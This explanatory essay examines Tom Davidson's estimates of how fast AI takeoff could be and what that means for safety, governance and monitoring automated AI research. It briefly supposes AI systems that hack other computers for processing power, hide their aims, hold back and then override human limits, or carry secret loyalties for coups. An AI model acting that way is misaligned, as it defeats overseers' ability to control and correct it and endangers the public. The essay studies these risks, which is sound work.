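# Tom Davidson on what fast AI takeoff implies for safety and governance

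## Davidson's estimate of how long the transition takes

In research on the future of AI, "takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from being very useful economically to surpassing humans at all cognitive work. Its length determines how much time people have during it to make the systems safe and adapt institutions. Earlier writing on how long takeoff would last relied mostly on verbal argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, held that AI capable of AI research would set off accelerating growth, but he did not attempt a numerical forecast. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that progress would be continuous and probably slow.

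Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, tried to calculate how long the transition would take. He did so at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving, and he has also worked at the British government's AI Security Institute, according to *Acceleration though AI-automated R&D*, a Faster, Please! podcast interview with him.

### What the estimate measures

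Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asked how many years would separate two levels of AI. "20%-AI" could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "100%-AI" could readily automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include anything a person could do remotely or does with the brain, such as part of a plumber's job. AI can "readily" automate a task if doing so is profitable, organisations could put the automation in place within a year if they made it a priority, and there are enough chips to run enough copies of the AI to replace the people doing the task.

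World output was about $100 trillion a year when Davidson wrote, and roughly half of it went to labour. AI that did 20% of that work would be worth about $10 trillion a year. He admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point for the transition, but a single success such as automated driving might account for 5%, and by 50% the world would already be changing drastically. He uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for AI that can perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. AGI becomes 100%-AI once there are enough chips for it to replace everyone doing those tasks.

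These definitions concern what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Davidson calls growth in AI's abilities "capabilities takeoff" and growth in its effects on the world "impact takeoff", and he expects them to run at different speeds. In a companion post on the lessons of the report, he guessed that going from 20%-AI to 100%-AI would take about 3 years, but that going from actual use of AI in 20% of economic tasks to actual use in more than 95% would take about 10. The second guess assumes that developers align AI, so that its goals and behaviour match what they and its users intend. He expected regulation, caution and slow decision-making to delay deployment, but much less so inside AI companies, which face fewer rules when they use AI on their own research and have strong incentives to do so. He also put the probability at about 15% that AI able to disempower humanity would exist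 before AI was adding even $3 trillion a year to the world economy.

### From a 10,000-fold gap to three years

Davidson estimates the length of the transition by dividing a distance by a speed, both measured in effective compute. Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. In Davidson's example, one arithmetic operation with 2025 algorithms might be worth ten with 2020 algorithms, so a training run of the same size would count as ten times larger. The framework assumes that some very large amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, and that better algorithms only reduce the amount needed.

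Davidson's best guess was that AGI needs 10,000 times the effective compute of AI that can do 20% of tasks, though he acknowledges that the evidence is thin. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size might cover the gap, which would make it nearly 100,000-fold. Correlations between brain size and intelligence suggest a gap closer to 100-fold. If some jobs require AI to train on tasks that last months, the gap could be well over 100,000-fold. He thought anything from 10-fold to 100-million-fold was plausible.

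The speed depends on three quantities that multiply together: the efficiency of algorithms, the computation a dollar buys, and the dollars spent on the largest training run. Davidson assumed that once investors grasped what AI was worth, algorithms would double in efficiency about every 2.2 years, while computation per dollar and worldwide spending on AI chips would each double about every 3 years at first. Each year, developers could also triple the share of the world's chips they devote to the largest run, until that share reached a ceiling. Together, these changes average half an order of magnitude of growth per year, so growing by four orders of magnitude takes eight years.

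In the simple version of Davidson's model, which assumes nobody uses AI to speed up the work, the transition takes eight years. His full model adds bottlenecks, which lengthen it to about 12 years, and then automation, which shortens it to 5. The method for modelling automation comes from growth economics. If AI takes over a fraction *x* of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*). Output rises further because AI soon does more of the automated tasks than people ever did, up to a limit that depends on how much the remaining human tasks hold back output. Davidson's best guess is that this limit is the cube of the minimum factor. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters multiplies it by between 4 and 64. The same arithmetic applies to research, so AI progress speeds up over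 the course of the transition.

The last reduction, from 5 years to 3, comes from accounting for uncertainty. Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn at random from ranges he thought reasonable. Some combinations are contradictory, since AGI cannot be both easy to train and an enormous gap away from present systems. Excluding them lowers the median gap to about 2,000-fold and the median takeoff to 4 years. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy removes another year.

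Davidson reached his own estimate by adjusting the model's output by eye to account for what the model leaves out. His distribution differs most from the model's at the ends. All figures are in years and are conditional on 100%-AI arriving by 2100.

| Percentile | Model, whole economy | Davidson's belief, whole economy | Model, AI software and chip research | Davidson's belief, AI software and chip research |
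|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

Davidson raised the probability of very short takeoffs because AI might improve in a sudden jump, and he put the chance of a large jump somewhere around the human range at about 6%. He lengthened his other estimates because companies take time to deploy systems, gather data and move staff to new work. The periods for AI research are longer only because they start earlier. By the time AI could automate 20% of the whole economy, it may already be able to do most AI research. The three-year figure is the middle of a range from about four months to two decades, and Davidson warned that even the range was not robust. He thought he would probably later find his numbers unreasonable, even given what he already knew when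 he made them.

He expected the next stage, from AGI to superintelligence, to be shorter, taking less than a year unless people deliberately slowed down. Superintelligence here means AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. AGI would multiply the labour available for software research more than tenfold, and human effort alone was already doubling software efficiency about once a year. He thought the first doubling after AGI might take a month or less.

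These estimates date from 2023, and several of their inputs are out of date. Davidson assumed that algorithms for AGI were doubling in efficiency every 2.5 years at the pace of the time. He chose this figure to be cautious and noted that a faster rate would shorten takeoff. By March 2025 he was using a doubling time of about six months for language models. He also assumed that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take around 10^36 operations, which put the median arrival of 100%-AI in 2043, and he considered AGI by 2030 unlikely. This training requirement affects the length of takeoff more than any other input. When he reran the model with a median requirement 100,000 times lower, 100%-AI arrived around 2034 and the median takeoff shrank to 1.7 years. His model therefore implies that anyone who now expects AGI much sooner than he did in 2023 should also expect a faster takeoff.

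Many of the simulated takeoffs of under a year happen because developers suddenly put a far larger share of the world's chips into one training run. Davidson estimated that this share could still grow 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold as of 2023, but only 10-fold to 100-fold by 2030. As developers use up the remaining room for growth, the fastest scenarios depend more on AI doing the research.

### When AI does the research

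In September 2023, Davidson gave a talk at the AI company Anthropic on how much AI could speed up its own development. The chips used to train a system can afterwards run an enormous number of copies of it, so fully automating AI research would add a huge amount of research labour to a field where, he said, only hundreds of people were advancing the best systems. The obvious worry is that ideas get harder to find, which Davidson answered with a small example.

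Suppose one AI writes three research papers in three months, and the findings double how efficiently it runs. The same chips can now run two AIs. The next doubling will be harder. If it takes four papers, the two AIs finish in two months and progress has sped up despite the harder problem, but if it takes eight, they need four months and progress has slowed. Progress therefore slows if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the one before. Even then, Davidson pointed out, progress could temporarily be ten times faster than usual.

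Davidson and the researcher Daniel Eth turned the example into an estimate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace without needing more chips. Eth and Davidson define *r* as the number of times software doubles in capacity when the total research ever done on it doubles once. Each doubling of software doubles the AI workforce, but the work required for the next doubling grows by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the last. Progress therefore accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The eight-paper case corresponds to an *r* of about 0.7.

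AI software can improve quickly even when progress is slowing, though much less quickly than when progress is accelerating. If the first doubling takes one month and *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and AI software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If *r* = 3 instead, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next three take 19 days, 12 days and under 8 days.

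Eth and Davidson could estimate *r* from past data because it also describes human research. The research group Epoch AI had found a central value of 1.4 for image recognition, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. The value was 0.8 for computer chess and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard optimisation problem. Eth and Davidson raised their guess to between 1 and 4 to account for improvements that these efficiency measurements miss, such as better fine-tuning and new abilities. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had a growing supply of chips, while in the scenario the supply does not grow.

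That range straddles the threshold, and they accordingly put the probability between 30% and 60% that fully automated AI research would lead to a software intelligence explosion if the stock of chips stayed fixed and people did nothing to prevent it. They gave this estimate in a footnote because they feared readers would anchor on it. In 2023 Davidson had called such an explosion more likely than not, so the later estimate is if anything slightly lower, even though the later work starts from much faster software progress.

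Holding the stock of chips fixed is also artificial. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe feedback loops in which AI also improves chip technology, or the whole chain of chip production. These loops could start more gradually and still become very fast, even if the software loop never takes hold.

How far a software explosion would run is harder to say. Davidson and Tom Houlden took up that question in another 2025 paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and their answer depends partly on how much more efficient AI could become than the human brain. To estimate this, Davidson interviewed people about possible improvements, collected their guesses and had others review them. When a reader objected that the resulting range was too narrow, he agreed that the criticism was fair and that a wider range would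 put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

### Scarce chips for experiments

Davidson thinks the strongest objection to rapid software progress is that AI research depends on experiments, and large ones occupy many chips for weeks or months. A million automated researchers waiting for results would not make progress much faster than a thousand. Economists often raise such bottlenecks with him, and in the extreme version of their view, no amount of research labour could more than double or triple the pace of progress.

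Davidson replies that abundant labour could make better use of the same chips. AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop runs as soon as the answer is clear, and choose experiments for a whole company at once instead of team by team. They could test ideas on small models and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted aspects of GPT-4's performance from far smaller runs. They could also concentrate on improvements that need little computation, such as better prompts and tools for a finished model. Forethought adds that more efficient algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments over time.

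These are ways around the bottleneck, but nobody had measured how much they would help. A commenter on Davidson's talk offered some evidence against them, noting that universities and open-source projects have far more contributors than the leading AI companies but have made relatively little progress, presumably because they lack chips. The historical record doesn't settle the matter, because software improved while computing power was growing quickly, and researchers may simply have been collecting the easy gains at each new scale.

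A related objection is that if every new generation of AI needs months of training, the length of the training runs limits the pace of progress. Davidson replied that a company that has found a 10,000-fold software improvement could train for one month instead of three and keep a 3,333-fold gain. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes three quarters as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. He estimated that retraining would multiply the time from fully automated AI research to superhuman AI by between one and three.

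These objections weaken some of Davidson's estimates more than others. His three-year median already includes growing supplies of chips and money, and automation shortens the period by a factor of only about 2.5 overall. Without automation, his best-guess scenario lasts 8 to 12 years, which is still short for a change of this size. A strict limit of two or three times the current speed of research would far more seriously weaken his guess that superintelligence follows AGI within a year, because that guess relies on research running many times faster than it does now.

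### Skills that AI cannot practise in a data centre

Reed (2026) raises a different objection in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepting that AI research may speed up but denying that general superintelligence would follow. Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that AI companies lack the data for them to practise most things. Code is unusual because the text is the work itself, whereas for most jobs the available text describes the work or gives advice about it. Reed suggests that training on such text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. More efficient learning would not help where the relevant data do not exist.

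Reed thinks simulation would not supply them either. Automated researchers cannot tell whether they are improving at a task if they never see real results, and some information doesn't exist until customers and competitors act. He notes that on SWE-Bench, a well-known test of programming ability, human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept. A sealed-off AI improving itself against such tests would get better at the tests, but not necessarily at the work they are meant to measure. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Reed concludes that superintelligence in most fields will have to wait for companies to deploy AI across the economy and learn from the results.

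This concerns a gap that Davidson had acknowledged. His 2023 model treats computation and software as the inputs to AI development and leaves out data and training environments. He wrote that takeoff could be slower if these took a long time to increase, and faster if they did not. The omission looks more serious now because, by Reed's account, companies make much of their progress by building such environments one at a time, with an engineer spending about a week on each observed failure. But AI might take over that engineering, since it is also cognitive work. The main question is whether an AI could build a useful environment for, say, running a company without having watched real companies succeed and fail. Reed thinks it could not, though he calls part of his case a guess.

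In his 2023 post, Davidson gave takeoff about a 40% chance of lasting more than five years, chiefly because AI may be far better at some tasks than others. He expected AI to do well where data are plentiful, answers are easy to check and mistakes do little harm, which is close to Reed's list. A reader persuaded by Reed can therefore favour the longer takeoffs that Davidson already considered possible.

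The two cannot both be right about what comes after AGI. Reed argues that an AI that matched professionals at every task would still have to run companies or watch its prototypes crash to surpass them, and that this would take more than a year. But he exempts coding from the argument, and AI research is largely coding, so research inside the AI companies could still accelerate sharply even if he is right about the rest of the economy.

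## Why a short transition leaves little time to make AI safe and adapt institutions

Davidson cares how long takeoff lasts because of what people would have to get done during it. His 2023 *Takeoff speeds report*, the full document behind the three-year estimate, gives five reasons why speed matters. A faster takeoff leaves less time to respond to warnings and to do the most useful alignment research, and it tends to leave power in fewer hands. Takeoff speed also affects when AGI arrives and how much the world will have changed by then. The argument depends on takeoff being short compared with the time that safety research and lawmaking take, not on it lasting exactly three years.

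### Learning from systems that are not yet dangerous

Davidson expects researchers to learn most from AI systems that closely resemble dangerous ones but cannot yet cause a catastrophe. A safety method that works on these systems is more likely to work on their successors, because the successors would share much of their structure and behaviour. A faster takeoff gives developers less time to work with these systems.

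In a 2023 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Davidson gave an example of what researchers might need that time for. Suppose developers reward an AI for correct answers to mathematical problems and let it search the internet and plan its own approach. It might come to care about pleasing its users or only about correct answers, and either would be consistent with the rewards. An AI that cared only about answers would still understand that people object to harm, so it would avoid causing obvious harm. But it might break into other computers to get more processing power, and if nobody noticed, the success would reinforce the habit. Davidson stressed that this was an illustration and that he did not think these particular events likely.

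Developers who have a few years to work with an AI system may catch it breaking into computers while it is still weak enough to correct. Their chances are much worse if it goes from well below human ability to well above it within a year. Davidson therefore wants them to go especially slowly around human level, where they could try many alignment techniques and develop tests that an AI could not easily game. He thinks a few months would be far too short for this unless companies had agreed beforehand to slow down.

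### New dangers while old safeguards fail

In his talk at Anthropic, Davidson argued that methods developed on weak AI systems might stop working on strong ones just as the most dangerous abilities emerge, which would make the lack of time matter more. Developers train language models to predict text, and the models acquire other abilities that nobody can fully predict or test for. He expected that around the time AI research is fully automated, these abilities would include extreme persuasion, designing new kinds of weapons, and coordinating with other AI systems in ways people had not anticipated. Meanwhile, people would lose the ability to understand and oversee what the systems were doing.

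AI surpassing human ability would cause all of these problems, so they would coincide even in a slow takeoff. But the faster the takeoff, the further AI advances before anyone discovers that a safety method has failed. Davidson estimated that software progress at ten times the 2023 pace could produce a jump in one year like the one from GPT-2 to almost GPT-4, starting from a system that could already do the work of the best AI researchers.

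Davidson's reasons for expecting alignment methods to break down were largely theoretical. But he could point out that developers did not reliably control even 2023's systems, which users could trick into ignoring their safety rules.

### Warnings that come too late

A warning shot is clear evidence of serious AI risk that arrives in time to respond, such as an AI plainly seeking power against its developers' wishes. Davidson worries that in a fast takeoff fewer people will be paying attention when the evidence appears, and those who are will have less time to act on it. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, said she had always assumed that people would become alarmed once AI could do what humans do, and would insist on making it safe. She realised that nobody will have time to do this if AI goes from below human level to well beyond it within months.

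Economic statistics are an unreliable way to detect dangerous AI early. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson warns that growth figures may show the effects of AI only long after developers have built systems with dangerous abilities. In the extreme case, regulation keeps AI out of the economy almost entirely until a misaligned AGI suddenly takes power.

But Davidson also wrote, in his post on the report's lessons, that he expects AI to be able to perform more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. So even a fast takeoff should include a stage when AI is impressive enough to worry people. There may be less evidence about what the systems are trying to do, since an AI that hides its aims gives no warning of them.

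### Research and law on the same calendar

A fast takeoff could do damage even if developers keep control of their systems. Davidson gave the example of everyone suddenly having access to a superhumanly persuasive AI when society has no institutions to deal with it. He thought the whole world should help decide whether the transition to superintelligence takes one year or ten, and that no private company should decide this alone.

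To take an example that is not Davidson's, suppose an alignment study takes six months and each study builds on the results of the last. Researchers can run many studies at once, but a study that builds on earlier results has to wait for them. A one-year takeoff therefore leaves time for two successive studies, a three-year takeoff for six, and a ten-year takeoff for 20.

For comparison, the European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to entry into force. The European Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. The Council and the European Parliament agreed on the law in December 2023, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024). Its first prohibitions applied from February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose AI models from August 2025, according to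 the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, were due to apply in August 2026. In June 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement. The prohibitions took nearly four years to go from proposal to application, and the high-risk rules will take more than six and a half, or more than seven for AI built into products.

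| Length of takeoff | Successive six-month studies | Growth in effective compute during each study | Where the AI Act stood after the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 100-fold | Member states had not yet agreed their position |
| 3 years | 6 | About 5-fold | Agreed, but not in force |
| 10 years | 20 | About 1.6-fold | All the main rules due to have applied for over two years |

The third column spreads Davidson's best guess of a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute between 20%-AI and AGI evenly over the period. In a one-year takeoff, the leading systems at the end of each study would have 100 times the effective compute of those at the start. This somewhat exaggerates the contrast between short and long takeoffs, because very short takeoffs are more likely if the gap is small. Progress would also speed up during takeoff, so the last studies would be more out of date when they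 finished than the first.

Governments can move faster than they did on the AI Act, which is a large and contested law. The amendment that postponed its high-risk rules took about eight months from proposal to entry into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But eight months is most of a one-year takeoff, and the amendment mainly adjusted an existing law. AI might also shorten the studies, which is one reason Davidson wants companies to commit AI labour to safety.

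### Power in fewer hands

When takeoff is fast, AI progress has less time to spread between companies and countries. A company's six-month lead over its rivals is a twentieth of a ten-year takeoff but half of a one-year takeoff. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson says this raises the chance that someone gains a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for complete world domination.

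Software progress could widen such a lead without any new chips. Davidson observed that a tenfold efficiency gain would mostly make a 2023 chatbot cheaper to run, but for AI that can do a researcher's job, it would be like going from 30 million workers to 300 million. He saw this as a reason for caution even among people who don't worry about alignment. If a company solved alignment perfectly, it would control an obedient superintelligence, and he thought no company could legitimately claim that much power.

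Davidson developed the point in a 2025 Forethought paper on AI-enabled coups, written with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. People who seize power have traditionally needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI that can replace them removes this check. The paper describes leaders who openly build AI workforces loyal to themselves, and developers who give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. It also describes a small group that keeps for itself the AI abilities most useful for a coup, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. A fast takeoff makes such exclusive access more dangerous, because a group only months ahead could have far stronger systems than everyone else, and outsiders would have little time to find out about them.

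### Gradual progress can still be fast

Much of this argument seems weaker if AI improves gradually. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that before anyone builds AGI, someone will build a slightly worse version that already transforms the world. He called takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, with an eight-year doubling likewise coming before a two-year one. Davidson interprets this as AI having a moderately transformative effect for eight years before its effect becomes massive. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post about the debate.

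Davidson agrees that progress will probably be continuous but thinks it could still be fast. He expected the effective compute in the largest training runs to grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly 100-fold. Even with no sudden jumps, he put the chance that takeoff would last less than a year at about 15%. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he made a rough comparison with brains. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, and he estimated that developers were already making AI systems' "brains" about three times bigger each year, counting better algorithms. At that rate, smooth growth would cover the gap between chimpanzee and human brain size in a year.

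The two forecasts differ less in economic growth than the words "slow" and "fast" suggest. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that each doubling of world output would take about half as long as the one before. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson guessed that a couple of doublings would each take only a third or a quarter as long as the one before, and that growth would then accelerate slightly less than Christiano expected. He thought there was a more than 20% chance that at least one doubling would take less than an eighth as long as the one before. None of the five doublings since 1913 took less than half as long as the previous one, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be abrupt by modern standards.

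Whether gradual progress gives enough warning depends on how long the response takes. Eight years would be just enough for the EU's AI Act to go from proposal to the last of its main rules taking effect, but three years would be too short.

### Slow adoption helps some institutions more than others

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society will have much longer. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society, because adoption of earlier technologies was slow and uncertain. They also expect institutions to shape how AI develops. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan wrote that people had work to do to prepare for catastrophic risks but were on track. He advised policymakers to improve resilience and help AI spread.

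Davidson accepts part of this. He allowed about ten years for deployment and expected the longest delays in regulated industries that deal directly with the public. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he also uses his growth model to calculate that unlimited cognitive labour would raise world output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed the same.

Davidson expects hardly any delay in adopting AI inside AI companies, because researchers there already understand the tools and can put up with faults that paying customers would not. AI could therefore pass human level in the companies' own research while hospitals and banks were still installing much earlier versions. Slow adoption would give hospitals and banks time to adjust without giving alignment researchers any extra time with the newest systems.

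A short transition could also give the public less warning. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that companies took decades to move from paper records to computers because they had to reorganise their work into pieces that a simple machine could handle. If AGI is only ten years away, they may never reorganise their work for weaker AI systems. The first AI to take over a fifth of someone's job might then be one that understands the whole job and could soon do nearly all of it. Very capable AI could also fit itself into a company's way of working, which would speed up adoption. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a similar argument in reply to *AI as Normal Technology*. It accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that AI must therefore resemble past technologies.

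Narayanan and Kapoor's case is most persuasive for harms that spread through ordinary use, such as job losses. If Reed is right that AI must be deployed across the economy before it can surpass people in most fields, slow adoption would also hold back AI's abilities, and their case would cover more of Davidson's argument. Slow adoption offers much less protection against a company whose AI seeks power, or against a thief who steals that AI, because neither has to wait for customers. If developers fail to align AI, Davidson expects its effects to grow faster than its abilities. Misaligned systems could hold back while humans limited their use, then override those limits all at once.

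### A shorter takeoff can start later

One advantage of a fast takeoff is that it may postpone AGI. For any given difficulty of building AGI, a slow takeoff brings AGI forward because AI good enough to speed up AI research arrives long before AGI does, while in a fast takeoff people have to do more of the work themselves. When Davidson tested this in his model, shortening takeoff by two years delayed 100%-AI by three years.

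Suppose a slower takeoff would run from 2030, when 20%-AI arrives, to 2035, while a faster one would run from 2035 to 2038. The faster takeoff gives people five more years to prepare beforehand and two fewer during it. By this arithmetic, which is not Davidson's, the slower takeoff is better for safety only if a year of preparation during takeoff is worth more than two and a half years beforehand. That may well be true for alignment research, if Davidson is right about how much researchers can learn from systems that are nearly dangerous. It is less clear for writing laws or securing data centres, much of which people can do before those systems exist.

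Preparations made early might also hold up better in a fast takeoff. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson notes that a slow takeoff gives weaker AI more time to change the world before AGI arrives, for instance by changing relations between great powers or the balance between attack and defence in cybersecurity. He suggests that a slow takeoff might therefore favour building general influence over making specific plans.

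In 2018, Christiano described the same trade-off from the opposite direction, writing that a slow takeoff seems to mean AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky objected that this phrasing was disingenuous. "Sooner" is correct if superintelligence is equally hard to build whether takeoff is slow or fast, but people who expect a slow takeoff often also think superintelligence is harder to build, so they may expect everything to happen later.

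Nobody knows how hard AGI is to build, but in Davidson's model, the easier it is, the sooner it arrives and the faster takeoff goes. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he gave two more reasons to expect a faster takeoff if AGI comes early. AI would add to the research workforce over just a few years, so progress would accelerate more abruptly, and developers would be less likely to run out of possible improvements to chips and algorithms before reaching AGI. Many people at the leading companies expected AGI in the 2020s or early 2030s, and Davidson said takeoff would probably last one or two years if they were right. If AGI is that easy to build, people will have less time to prepare both before takeoff and during it.

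## Which signs of automated AI research to track

If there will be little time to respond, people need to know early that the transition has begun. Davidson wants AI companies to look for signs of it in their own research, because economic figures would reveal it too late.

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson measures AI's economic effects by how long annual world economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. Growth has recently been about 3%, so 5% would suggest that something very unusual was happening, and at 20% he expects people would struggle to keep up. But AI could become dangerous before growth reached 5%. Growth is also a poor guide to AI's capabilities, because a shortage of physical capital can hold back output however much thinking AI does.

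In his 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson said AI might transform AI research before other fields because its strengths suit the work. Outsiders can see very little of this research. Anthropic knew roughly how many chips OpenAI would get and when, and could use this to judge how OpenAI's models would improve, but it could not see OpenAI's software. Davidson feared that merely suspecting a rival of rapid software progress would make a company less cautious.

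### Three measurements

Davidson asked companies to take measurements at several points in a model's life. Before training a new model, they would measure the pace of software progress. They would track how much less computation their algorithms need each year to train an equally good model, and how much test scores rise with better prompts and tools. If software progress had sped up a little with each new model, they could expect the next one to speed it up further.

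The speed at which AI abilities improve is the most direct measure of what worries Davidson, but it doesn't show what is causing any acceleration. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new method like this can speed up progress even if people do all the research.

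After training, the company would test the model on tasks typical of its researchers' work. If the model did very well on tasks that earlier models had failed, the company would have a warning before anyone used the model. But tests tend to use tasks with clear answers, while researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking.

Once some employees had the model, the company would survey them and run trials that randomly assign who may use it or for which tasks. Trials can reveal practical obstacles that tests miss. Surveys are easier to run, but employees have to guess how long their work would have taken without the model. Neither method directly measures how much faster the whole company is progressing, since researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for chips.

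### The speed trigger and the task trigger

Davidson proposed that a company should pause if it observes either of two signs before its safeguards are in place:

- **Speed trigger:** in less than 18 months, the company makes as much software progress as it would have made in three years at the 2020–2023 rate.
- **Task trigger:** its AI can complete a wide range of difficult AI research tasks on its own. The tasks should resemble real AI research as closely as possible.

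The speed trigger suits a gradual acceleration, which Davidson thought most likely, because software progress would reach twice its old pace well before it reached ten times that pace. The speed trigger would come too late if a single new model could suddenly do most of a researcher's job, because the company would see faster progress only after putting the model to work. The task trigger covers this case, since the company can run the tests as soon as training ends.

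Davidson also wanted surveys and trials to confirm that any faster progress was due to AI and not a random blip. If the evidence was still ambiguous after a trigger, he proposed giving the new model to a very small fraction of employees and measuring its effect on their productivity.

The speed trigger can be converted into a gain in efficiency using a figure from another part of Davidson's talk, though he did not do so himself. He cited Epoch AI's estimate that training algorithms had improved by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or about 2.5-fold, over the previous decade. Three years at that rate is 1.2 orders of magnitude, or 16-fold. The speed trigger is therefore a 16-fold gain in efficiency within 18 months, compared with 4-fold at the usual pace.

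But the 0.4 figure covers only training algorithms. Davidson's definition of software progress also includes fine-tuning, prompts and tools, which he thought might matter as much when combined. If they do, the usual pace is 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, and the trigger rises to a 250-fold gain. A 16-fold gain in 18 months would then be normal. A company therefore has to decide in advance which kinds of software progress to count and what pace to treat as usual.

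### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed public evidence about the pace of progress inside a company. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

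Using Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

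These figures describe overall progress, while Davidson's speed trigger concerns software alone. If computation grew no faster than before, software progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did. Ajeya Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of overall progress requires software progress to be two to three times as fast. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment.

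A rough calculation, neither METR's nor Davidson's, converts the estimates into Davidson's terms. It assumes that software and computation contributed equally to progress before October 2025, that only software progress sped up after that, and that index scores rise steadily with each doubling of effective compute. The last column covers the 18 months to October 2026, with progress at the old pace for the first six.

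| Estimate of overall speed-up | Implied speed-up in software | Years of software progress made in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 (bottom of the confidence interval) | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 2.8 (top of the confidence interval) | 4.6 | 5.1 |

The speed trigger requires more than three years of progress. METR's main estimate meets it, but an overall speed-up below 1.75 would not. The calculation uses the 2024–2025 pace as its baseline, whereas Davidson specified 2020–2023. If software was already improving faster by 2024, a smaller speed-up would be enough to meet the trigger. Anthropic has probably reached it, but the evidence isn't conclusive.

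Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, has a similar threshold. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the July 2026 version of this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. This is a higher bar than Davidson's, because doubling overall progress takes more than doubling software progress. But Anthropic can meet it earlier, because expected progress also counts.

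In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

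METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic later said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra believes it already has. The confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so no one can be sure whether the company is above or below the threshold of two, and the decision depends heavily on the judgement of whoever applies it.

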